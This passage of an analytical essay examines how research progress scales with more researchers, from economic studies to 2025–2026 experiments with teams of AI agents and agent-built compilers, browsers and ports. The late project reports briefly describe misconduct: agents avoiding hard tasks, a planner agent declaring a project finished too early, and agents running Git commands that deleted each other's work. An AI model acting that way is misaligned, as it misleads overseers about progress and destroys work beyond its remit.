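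Many researchers think that the average invention has become less important. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists studies of this question, including one by Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) of 2.9 million American patents, which found that patents had become less disruptive since the late 1970s. Most such studies use citation measures, which longer reference lists can distort, as in the dispute over team size. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding partly with evidence that does not rely on citations, such as a decline in the rate at which new firms displace old ones. But that decline would also fit Asterisk's explanation, since weaker competition could keep good inventions from displacing old products.

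### More researchers or more products?

Another theory is that the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, so the research effort on each product stays the same. Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products and improve each by 2% a year. If those numbers grow to 1,000 researchers and 100 products, each product still has 10 researchers and still improves by 2% a year. Research effort has risen tenfold without raising the growth rate, even though neither crowding nor harder ideas have made researchers less productive. Economists call theories of this kind second-wave endogenous growth models.

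Bloom and colleagues tried to test this explanation by studying individual products such as corn and computer chips, where growth per researcher also fell. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that this did not settle the question. It cites a reply by Aghion and others that old products may become harder to improve while entrepreneurs replace them with new ones that have more room for improvement.

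Trammell has a different objection to these models. In almost all of them, an economy could grow without limit in a very short time by concentrating its researchers on fewer and fewer products. He finds this implausible, partly because any country or large firm could have tried it. Only Young's (1998) model avoids this result. It assumes that additional researchers add very little to work on a single product, so a growing population has to develop new products to stay useful.

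The distinction between fixed-problem and growing-problem scaling applies here too. In Young's model, λ is very low for improving any one product, but an economy can still employ a growing number of researchers by giving them new products to work on. If the model is right, an exponent estimated from the whole economy is a poor guide to how much faster a large group could solve one problem. Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher.

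### Yudkowsky's argument from the history of science

Yudkowsky thought that science scales badly, and that an extra decade helps it much more than extra scientists do. He saw no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite the vast increase in the number of scientists. He acknowledged that this was only an impression and that he had a distant grasp of most fields.

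He considered whether problems have become harder while fields have added just enough scientists to keep progress constant. He found this plausible for Intel, which plans its future products and can hire accordingly. But scientific fields take whatever funding they can get, and he couldn't see who would coordinate their growth so precisely.

In the idea production function, if research effort grows faster than before, technology at first advances faster too. Ideas then become harder to find sooner, until growth settles at a new constant rate. Steady progress therefore requires only that research effort grow at a fairly steady rate, which rising populations and incomes could provide without anyone coordinating it. Yudkowsky's doubt about coordination thus does not refute the objection that easy discoveries came first.

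It doesn't prove him wrong, though, because steady growth is equally compatible with heavy crowding. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.64, a fivefold increase in research effort would speed up progress on problems of unchanged difficulty by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 3.3 at λ = 0.75.

Yudkowsky preferred to blame human institutions. One of his explanations draws on the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths are accepted only when their opponents die, because adding scientists doesn't make older ones retire sooner. Another is that countries can train people to publish papers but not to make important discoveries. If so, counting papers would overestimate how well science scales.

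He also suggested that an organization has room for only a few "heroes", after which other talented people stop trying to do important work. He offered this to explain why a startup of ten people often seems as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand, though he conceded that the mechanism was not especially plausible. Selection could also explain this impression. A thousand startups of ten people employ as many people as the corporation. If one startup matches the corporation's output and the rest achieve nothing, the startups are no more innovative per person, but people hear about the successful one.

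### Crowded fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied about 90 million papers in 241 subjects to look for crowding within fields. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous. The list of most-cited papers also changed more slowly, and new papers were less likely to ever join it.

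Researchers in a large field may be unable to keep up with all the new papers, and so fall back on well-known work that their colleagues will recognize. Someone who reads 250 papers a year can cover a quarter of a field that publishes 1,000, but only a four-hundredth of one that publishes 100,000. A good new idea may therefore go unnoticed through no fault of its author. Independent teams face this coordination problem too, because they still need others to find and use their results.

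But a field can progress just as fast while its most-cited papers change more slowly. Researchers who have settled on sound methods will keep citing them while using them to make discoveries. The field may also split into specialties whose leading papers never rank among the most cited in the whole field. Chu and Evans's results are therefore good evidence that attention becomes a bottleneck in large fields, but they don't show how much this lowers λ.

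### Simultaneous discovery

Duplication is easier to observe when several people make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such discoveries that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people had made 179 of them, three had made 51, four had made 17, and five or more had made the other 17.

We can roughly estimate λ from these counts with a simple model in which scientists search a fixed pool of possible discoveries at random, and each possible discovery has an average of μ finders. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, so triple discoveries are μ/3 times as common as double ones. Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles give a μ of about 0.85. At that value, scientists find 57% of the pool, and about a third of their finds repeat someone else's. Doubling the number of scientists would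 raise the share found to 82%, an increase of 43%, which implies a λ of about 0.5.

This estimate is fragile. Using quadruple and triple discoveries instead gives a μ of 1.3 and a λ of about 0.3. Historians are also more likely to notice a discovery made by five people than one made by two, which would exaggerate duplication. But the list omits scientists who abandoned a project because a rival published first, although they wasted effort too.

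The assumption of a fixed pool of problems matters even more. Calculus gave mathematicians many new problems, so solving problems can add to the pool. If the number of worthwhile problems doubled along with the number of scientists, the rate of duplication would stay the same and λ would be 1. Counts of simultaneous discoveries can therefore show how much effort scientists waste now, but not how that waste changes as a field grows.

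### Large populations

Some evidence suggests that the number of new ideas rises at least in proportion to population. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history, better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. He therefore used population growth as a rough measure of how fast technology was improving. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large should grow at about twice the rate. Kremer found that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the world's population from prehistory until the second half of the twentieth century.

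This fits a λ of 1 if ideas did not become harder to find. If they did, λ must have been above 1 for growth to keep pace with population. Bloom and colleagues mention that Kremer considered a λ above 1, since people in larger networks may benefit more from each other's ideas.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, which together formed the largest region, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The ranking fits his theory, but the five regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate, and his population figures for prehistory are educated guesses.

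Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied a more uniform set of societies in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the kinds of fishing and foraging tools used on ten Pacific islands or island groups around the time of early European contact. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people as Malekula and 5.5 times as many kinds of tools, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3.

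That exponent is not λ, because the size of a toolkit depends on both how many tools people invented over centuries and how many they forgot. Small populations may have fewer tools because the last expert sometimes dies before teaching anyone, even if each person invents just as much. The data also vary a good deal. The Trobriand Islands had fewer kinds of tools than Tikopia, despite having about five times as many people. The study supports the claim that large populations maintain more technology, but it doesn't show how much faster they invent.

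### Cities

Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), found that patents in American metropolitan areas rose as population to the power 1.27. A city twice as large therefore had about 2.4 times as many patents. This looks like a λ above 1, with each person becoming more inventive as the city grows.

The same study shows that the advantage comes mostly from having more inventors. The number of inventors rose as population to the power 1.25, almost as fast as patents, whose exponent was 1.27. Doubling a city's population was therefore associated with only about 1.4% more patents per inventor. Employment in private research and development rose even faster, with an exponent of 1.34, so patents per research worker were slightly lower in large cities. Patents grew as the number of research workers to the power 1.27/1.34, or about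 0.95.

A λ of 0.95 would still be much higher than most estimates from economies, but it could be inflated because talented people tend to move to large cities and firms put their best laboratories there. If the average researcher in a large city is more able, the city can lose a lot of effort to crowding and still produce as many patents per researcher as a small one. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), Enrico Moretti followed the same inventors as they moved and found that they patented more after moving to a larger cluster in their field. This is evidence that being in a larger cluster itself makes inventors more productive, although some may have moved because they were about to start a promising project.

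Cities are also an example of growing-problem scaling. Inventors in a city work for many firms on many problems, and they use ideas from outside the city. If they all worked on one chip design, an exponent of 0.95 would be far too optimistic.

### Why measured λ may be too low

When a field expands quickly, part of the new money goes into higher salaries. Suppose a field's budget triples, but it has to pay its researchers 50% more to attract enough of them. It can then employ only twice as many people. If they produce twice as many results, there is no crowding and λ is 1. But an economist who measures research effort by spending would see three times the effort for twice the output, and calculate a λ of 0.63.

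Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by the average wage of college graduates. This corrects for pay rises across the economy but not for salaries that rise only in the expanding field. Their method also counts equipment as research effort, so it describes fields in which laboratories grow along with staff.

Growing fields may also recruit weaker researchers. If the most able people enter first, each new group lowers the average, and output per person falls even without duplicated work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attribute around half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to this decline in average ability. If a measured λ is 0.75, halving its shortfall from 1 raises it to about 0.875. A field that grew tenfold with researchers of constant ability would then progress 7.5 times as fast, instead of 5.6 times.

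Estimates based on headcount need this correction because they treat the thousandth recruit as equal to the first. Dividing spending by a standard wage already adjusts for ability, since weaker researchers usually earn less and so count as less than one full researcher each. Bloom and colleagues gave this as their main reason for using a λ of 1. Correcting such an estimate again for ability would count the same effect twice.

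Other errors make λ look too high. Promising fields attract money and people, so some of the extra output would have come without the newcomers. Correcting only for wages and talent would therefore make the estimate too high. An economist would also have to find fields that grew for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a change in immigration law or a war.

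## Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI agents are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Researchers can start a hundred identical copies of an agent, let some work alone and others in teams, and then run the whole trial again. They can't double a human research field overnight, or give a person the same problem twice without them remembering the first attempt, but experiments with agents come close to both. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have run such trials with groups of 2 to 100 agents.

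The results depend heavily on what the researchers held equal. If ten agents each get as much time as a lone agent, they do ten times the work and should score higher. If the ten split one agent's time among them, they have lost nothing to coordination as long as they match its score.

### Teams against lone agents

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) held the number of agents and their hours equal. They gave copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, 12 tasks that a program can score. These included writing fast code for graphics chips, filling gaps in a formal proof and locating a source of groundwater pollution from measurements in wells. Each agent worked for 12 hours (six on one of the tasks) in its own copy of the environment. Members of a team could also post notes to a shared forum, but they had no manager and no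 assigned roles. A team's score was the best result any member achieved.

Each task had about 100 runs by lone agents and ten by teams of ten. To estimate the best score ten lone agents would get working separately, the researchers averaged the best scores from every possible set of ten lone runs. They could then compare one team of ten with the best of ten lone agents, and the best of ten teams with the best of 100 lone agents. The table shows six of the tasks, each scored on its own scale.

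| Task | Best of 10 alone | One team of ten | Best of 100 alone | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the nodes of a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Fast chip code, first task | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
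| Fast chip code, second task | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Across all 12 tasks, one team of ten scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten lone agents. The best of ten teams scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 lone agents and won on ten tasks. Much of both advantages came from the formal proof, where the best of ten teams scored almost three times as high as the best of 100 lone agents. Without that task, the average advantages are 3% and 12%.

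In the same number of hours, team members used up to 2.2 times as much computing as lone agents, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). But five teams of ten, with half as many agents in total, also beat the best of 100 lone agents on eight of the 12 tasks. Teams would therefore probably have won most of the tasks even if both sides had used the same number of tokens.

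The advantage came from sharing discoveries and was clear only with more than two agents. On the network task, pairs of agents that could talk to each other averaged 57.4 after six hours, while the better of two agents working alone averaged 57.6. On the second chip task, almost every attempt failed, so even ten agents had little to share.

Copies that work alone are worth much less when nobody picks out the best result. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested groups whose members worked separately and whose answers the system joined together without checking. These groups succeeded on 37% of tasks, compared with 47% for a single agent with the same total budget.

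### How large one team should be

Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of 16 to 100 agents on four tasks. Scores rose with team size at first, but on all four tasks a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than one team of 100. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 lone agents.

The drop after 64 may be due to chance. Only one or two teams of each size attempted each task, and if the two sizes were equally good, scores would still fall on all four tasks one time in sixteen. The forum was also poorly suited to large teams. In the largest teams it held thousands of posts, but its index listed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts. A better forum might have let larger teams keep improving.

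On one task, inferring underground structures from gravity measurements, the team of 100 scored higher than the average team of ten, 27.5 compared with 22.3. However, the best of ten teams of ten scored 34.6, so splitting the 100 agents into ten teams and taking the best result would have worked better. The best team size also varied by task. On the network task, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100.

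Kim and colleagues put the limit much lower, concluding that beyond three or four agents, each has too little capacity left for reasoning. Their groups shared a fixed budget, so each new agent left less for the others, whereas every agent that Wang and colleagues added brought its own 12 hours. Kim's limit is therefore relevant to how to divide a given amount of work, and Wang's to whether to add more.

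The limit of three or four agents is also less firm than it sounds. It rests partly on a formula in which the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) grows roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, close to the growth in pairs that Brooks described. But the main trials had at most four agents, and with three agents the number of turns ranged from 11 to 26 depending on how the group was organized. The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, although the study never tested a group that large. In a side test with up to nine agents, groups using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

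### Work that divides and work that doesn't

In their main trials, Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of six benchmarks, nine models and five ways of organizing the work. On a financial analysis benchmark, groups led by an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others, scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting objects in the game Minecraft, every type of group scored at least 39% lower than a single agent, and groups whose agents worked separately scored 70% lower.

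The records of these runs show why. In the financial task, one agent could read the news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations, while a single agent ran its searches one at a time and covered less material. In PlanCraft, one agent can make a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The orchestrated group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory.

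The average effect across all benchmarks was −0.3%, so with a fixed budget, the groups lost almost nothing to coordination overall. But the average is a poor guide to any particular task, because individual results varied by tens of percentage points in both directions.

Only some of the work of building a large program can be divided. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with one that could delegate to as many as 20 subagents at once. The agents worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had to build whole programs. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks and measured the share of hidden tests that the finished programs passed. NL2Repo gives the agent only a written specification, while ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program it has to rebuild, which it can run to compare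 results.

With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents raised the average score on NL2Repo from 67.7% to 70.6%, at 3.8 times the cost, and on ProgramBench from 76.2% to 77.4%, at 3.2 times the cost. A single agent with the same budget did at least as well. Both gains are small compared with the difference between two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task, which averaged about 7 points.

Subagents gave an early lead only where the tests checked modules one by one, as in NL2Repo. After five minutes on that benchmark, programs written with subagents passed 47% of the tests and those written without them passed 17%. Subagents gave no early lead on ProgramBench, where the tests run the whole program and none can pass until the file that connects the modules is written. An agent with subagents typically started that file after 11.6 minutes, and a single agent after 9.0 minutes.

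Lyu and colleagues also let agents work for many hours on a few large programs. In one run, the main agent built the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and gave each of its nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries had to call back into the core, but no agent had built the connection they needed. The team's version failed 76 tests that the single agent's version passed, and the missing connection accounted for 69 of them. In another run, the main agent of a team building a compiler added a check that rejected valid programs. It then ran 27 tests of its own and missed the error, because every test program was one line long.

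But dividing a program can also improve it. A single agent building a tool to display differences between files wrote all 7,728 lines in one file and kept editing it with little improvement. A team split its version into 22 files and finished with a clearly higher score, even at equal cost.

### When nobody has all the data

Groups fare worse when every agent starts with a different part of the information. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents on 30 algorithmic problems, using three open models from 2025. Each agent held an equal share of the data, and the total data grew with the group. The baseline was a single agent with all the data. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B on two kinds of problem. In the first, agents only have to combine their partial results, for example to find the largest number. In the second, any agent's data may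 affect any other's answer, as in sorting a list.

| Agents (and shares of data) | Combining results: one agent with all the data | Combining results: group | Sorting and similar: one agent with all the data | Sorting and similar: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

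With 50 agents, the group's success rate was 46% lower than the single agent's on the easier problems and zero on the harder ones. Much of the decline down the table is unrelated to coordination, because the single agent also did worse as the data grew. On the easier problems, the group's success rate fell by a factor of 8.2 between 2 and 100 agents, while the single agent's fell by a factor of 4.8. Coordination accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

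The agents communicated in roughly the right patterns. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, although nobody had told them to. But they often failed to turn the information they exchanged into a correct answer. In a sample of runs, agents submitted an answer too early in 37%, disagreed about the answer in 30% and miscalculated from complete data in 29%. Some runs had more than one of these problems. One agent in a group of 100 answered after hearing from only 28 others. In another group of 100, 86 agents agreed on one answer, while the other 14 gave 11 different answers.

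Communication did not take up a larger share of each agent's effort as groups grew, as it does in Brooks's argument. Each agent using DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, sent about 14 messages in groups of both 20 and 100. The limit on the number of rounds may have held this figure down. Missing information therefore hurt large groups more than time spent communicating did.

The test is also stricter than most organizations would be, because it scores every agent's answer. A company with 100 employees usually needs only one of them to report the total.

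### Duplication and copying

The forum posts that Wang and colleagues collected show how agents try to avoid duplicating work. In the pollution task, an answer consists of nine numbers describing the source, and each agent could test one answer every two minutes. Most teams began to announce which combination they would try next, though nobody had suggested that they do so. In two runs where the researchers could match these announcements to the tests, 43% of the announcements named an untried combination that the agent then tested within two minutes, but a third named one that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

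At most a fifth of the teams adopted this habit on the other tasks, except for the second chip task, where 40% did.

Agents also copied each other's successes. In one team of nine working on the pollution task, six of the other eight agents resubmitted one agent's new best answer within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying lets everyone build on the best solution so far, but it also ends the search for different ones. Wang and colleagues think this is why a large team stops improving, and why it helps to run ten teams that can't see each other's work.

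Managers made teams worse in this study, although a manager could in principle prevent duplication. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned all the work and received all the reports, while the other nine agents had no direct contact with each other. On the network task, the pollution task and the first chip task, these teams did worse than both ordinary teams and lone agents, because workers waited for instructions and learned of discoveries only through the orchestrator. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5.

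This seems to contradict the success of orchestrators in financial analysis. The difference may be that a manager can see in advance how to split a financial report into topics, but can't know which of many attempts to improve a program will succeed. Radner's fast hierarchies also depend on managers being able to combine partial results easily, and this is easier with a report than with a half-finished optimization.

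### How much copies differ

Copies of one model varied a lot on the network task, although they have the same knowledge and weaknesses and so might all have failed in the same way. Agents working alone averaged 52 points with a standard deviation of 12. The best of 100 scored 81.5, almost exactly the top score expected from 100 independent attempts if scores follow a bell curve.

On the first chip task, the same bell-curve calculation predicts a best score of 15.5, but the best of 100 lone agents reached only 11.8. Many of them ended up just below 12, as if they had run into the same obstacle. Eight of the ten teams got past it. Copies differ in luck, but they can share a limit that running more of them alone won't overcome. The calculation overestimated the best lone agent's score on nine of the 12 tasks. Failed runs also account for some of that gap, because they widen the spread of scores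 without making very good runs more likely.

Stronger models' scores may vary less between agents. On the network task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 83.0 on average and the best of five scored 84.6, which suggests a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points. An organization that runs many copies of such a model gains little from picking the best copy's result.

Kim and colleagues measured overlap by how similar the agents' outputs were in meaning, where 1 means identical. It averaged 0.48 among agents that never communicated, 0.50 among agents that debated and 0.41 under an orchestrator. Debate therefore didn't make the agents divide up the work, and having an orchestrator assign them different parts reduced the overlap only slightly. We can't tell from these figures whether copies overlap more than people do, because nobody measured people on the same tasks.

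The evidence that mixing different models helps is weak. Of 13 mixed groups tested on a web-search benchmark, those with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points lower than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated scored 2 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger member.

### Stronger models gain less from company

Wang and colleagues repeated eight of their tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B. Teams of ten still beat lone agents on three tasks and tied with them on three more. Lone agents were slightly ahead on the other two, though on one of these both eventually reached the maximum score. One of the two was the formal proof, which had produced most of the teams' earlier 27% average advantage.

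Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks. Subagents added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with the newer GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the 30 random tasks, the gains instead rose from 1.2 to 1.5 to 4.7 points, though more than half of the last gain came from a single program. The evidence that subagents become less useful as models improve is therefore limited to hard tasks.

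One reason for the decline may be that older models stop too early when they work alone. Lyu and colleagues gave a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent a one-sentence instruction to explore the original program thoroughly before writing its own and to check every behavior before finishing. This raised its average score on the hard tasks by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while using subagents raised it by 8.8 points and cost 275% more. The median gains were further apart, at 1.3 points for the instruction and 4.9 for subagents, so the instruction mostly helped on a few programs where the agent had stopped much too soon. GPT-6.1 Sol already works about twice as long on its own, and the instruction didn't help it.

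Many weaker agents can sometimes replace a few stronger ones. A team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. When Wang and colleagues compared five GPT-5.6 Sol agents with as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. On the formal proof, eight teams totaling 80 Qwen agents scored 52.0, while the five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9. A program picked the best result in these experiments, whereas Kasparov's opponents had no program to identify the best of their suggested moves.

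### Why a higher score is not a speed-up

The same percentage lead in score can correspond to very different numbers of lone agents, depending on how quickly scores rise as more of them try, so a 14% higher score doesn't mean a team is 14% faster. On the network task, a team of ten scored 14% higher than ten lone agents, and it would take about 70 lone agents to match it. On the first chip task, even 100 lone agents scored below the average team, while about ten were enough to match a team at placing advertisements.

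Converting scores into time is even less reliable. On the network task, a lone agent's average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, while a pair reached 57.4 in six hours. If the lone agent kept improving at that rate, it would need about 52 hours to match the pair, which would make the pair almost nine times as fast, with a parallel efficiency above 4. Teamwork doesn't explain this gain, since the better of two agents that never communicated did just as well. The lone agent was stuck, so a second attempt helped far more than giving the first more time.

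The coding runs come closer to measuring speed, because each ended when the agent considered the program finished. On NL2Repo, subagents cut the average time from 26.6 to 19.3 minutes, a speed-up of 1.4 for 3.8 times the cost. On the random ProgramBench tasks, the speed-up ranged from 0.75 (a slowdown) with GPT-6 Sol to about 1.2 with GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures slightly understate the benefit, because the programs written with subagents also passed more tests.

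The number of experiments can also grow faster than the progress they produce. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of eight AI workers, each with its own graphics chip, on 30 past machine-learning competitions. Whenever a worker finished, the system gave it a promising earlier solution to improve. Because the workers didn't wait for each other, eight ran about eight times as many experiments as one. On average, the system did better than 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours, and this rose to only 83.1% after 72 hours.

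Running eight times as many experiments may not make the work eight times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A single experiment could run for up to nine hours, and only two of that length can run in sequence in a day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the system's performance follows a predictable curve, which also holds for other language models. But the curve is based on competition rankings, which would have to be converted into time before it could give a value of λ.

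The largest groups in these studies had 100 agents (Wang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues), 21 (Lyu and colleagues), nine (Kim and colleagues) and eight (Hambardzumyan and colleagues). Extrapolating from these groups to a million copies is as risky as extrapolating from small human groups.

### Comparison with human groups

Losses that come from the structure of the task look much the same in groups of people and groups of agents. Both do well when members can work on separate parts and badly when each step depends on the last. The Lua interpreter failed where its parts had to fit together, which is the kind of work Brooks warned about. How well either kind of group does also depends on whether someone can recognize a good answer, as in the puzzles Laughlin studied.

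The teams of agents did better than human groups by the psychologists' standard. In *The Task Space*, human groups beat the best member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in only 26% of conditions. Teams of ten agents beat the best of ten lone agents on eight of 12 tasks, and teams of two to nine did so in 48 of 65 combinations of task and size. But the agents had 12 hours and an automatic scorer, which most of the human groups lacked. People might also gain more from working together under those conditions.

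The agents didn't slack off in teams either. Agents in teams in the forum experiment used at least as many tokens as lone agents, although they used some of them to read posts. By contrast, people in teams of 32 each put in about 30% less effort on the typhoon map than people who worked alone. An agent can also put an entire solution into one post for a teammate to run minutes later, while human experts rarely pass on their work that completely.

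Fast copying may limit large teams of agents, since a good solution spreads before the agents have explored the alternatives. People who are slower to learn of each other's work, or more stubborn, may keep pursuing more approaches. The agents in SILO-BENCH also submitted answers when they had heard from only a fraction of their colleagues, a mistake that a competent human team usually would not make. Newer models might make it less often, since GPT-6.1 Sol already checks its own work for longer than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

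The sizes of the losses are harder to compare than their causes because the baselines differ. In Boehm's model of software projects, finishing in three quarters of the normal time takes 23% more effort. The coding agents on NL2Repo finished in about the same fraction of the time but cost 283% more. Boehm started from teams already the right size for projects lasting months or years, while the agents started from a single worker on a job of less than half an hour. On a job that short, explaining the task to each subagent takes up a much larger share of the work.

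## Reports from large projects run by AI agents

Explaining the work to each agent takes a smaller share of a job that lasts weeks. In 2026, engineers at two companies reported on three jobs of about that length, each with 16 to several hundred agents working on one program. Nicholas Carlini described an experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Wilson Lin described how agents at Cursor, a company that sells programming tools, wrote a web browser in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner explained how agents translated Bun, Anthropic's popular set of tools for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

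| Project | Agents at once | Duration | Code written | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | 100,000 lines | Just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | Several hundred | About a week | Over 1 million lines | Trillions of tokens |
| Port of Bun | Up to 64 | 11 days | About 1 million lines | About $165,000 |

### A C compiler

Carlini asked copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. No agent managed the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git made the second choose another. The agents merged their own changes, which often conflicted.

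The work was easy to divide at first, because each agent could pick a different failing test from hundreds of separate ones. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, which is one huge program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

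Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to get the agents working in parallel again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. As with the knockout tournament for finding the largest number, a better method let more workers help with the same problem. But this method required a finished compiler to compare with, and a team building something new wouldn't have an equivalent.

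Agents often rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the program, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. In each of the nearly 2,000 sessions, the agent also started with no memory of the project and spent significant time getting oriented.

The compiler could build a working kernel, but it relied on GCC for one startup step on ordinary PC processors. The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, called the compiler a competent textbook implementation in a review that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Carlini tried hard to remove several remaining flaws, but new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. He thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. If so, more copies of the same model would probably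 not have helped much.

### A web browser

Cursor's agents also started without a manager. They claimed tasks in one shared file, which only one agent could edit at a time. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three, an efficiency of 5% to 15%. They spent most of their time waiting for the file, partly because agents forgot to release it. When Lin let them edit without waiting, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

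He then tried giving the agents different roles. In one version, a lead agent handed out tasks according to a fixed plan, and the whole system had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, a single agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. It had too much to do, and sometimes stopped assigning work or declared the project finished too early.

In the final design, a planner splits the project and can give parts of it to subplanners, which can split them further. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Workers never communicate with each other, so the number of reports grows with the number of tasks rather than with the number of pairs of workers.

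Checking the work also slowed the agents down. One agent had to approve every merge, and hundreds of workers queued behind it until Lin removed the role. He had also required the program to be free of errors before each commit, so a single typo could stop everyone, and many agents would get in each other's way trying to fix it. Lin decided to accept a small, steady number of errors, which an agent could clean up before a release. The system reached a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour.

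The agents shared one large computer, and its disk became a bottleneck when hundreds of them compiled the browser at once. A later run split the browser into many self-contained parts. Its agents spent much less time compiling, and throughput was several times higher.

Lin reports that the final design gives "linear scaling of token throughput", so twice as many agents would read and write about twice as much text, but they would not necessarily finish a browser twice as fast. The agents' first simple browser had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on his initial instructions. However well the agents had divided the work, much of it would have gone into the wrong design.

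### The port of Bun

Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig were split across 1,448 files, so agents could translate different files at the same time. Its tests, which made more than a million checks, were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes.

Sumner, who created Bun and supervised the port, first settled questions that affected every file, because dozens of agents might otherwise each have invented their own conventions. He spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for translating Zig into Rust. He then had agents determine how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and tried the rules on three files.

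The port ran as about 50 workflows, each repeating the same steps for a long list of tasks. Typically, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. With 64 agents in groups of four, half were reviewers.

About two minutes into the full translation, agents began running Git commands that hid or deleted each other's unfinished work. The disk was too small for every agent to have its own copy of the project, so Sumner banned those commands and had groups of 16 agents share four copies. Even then, one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

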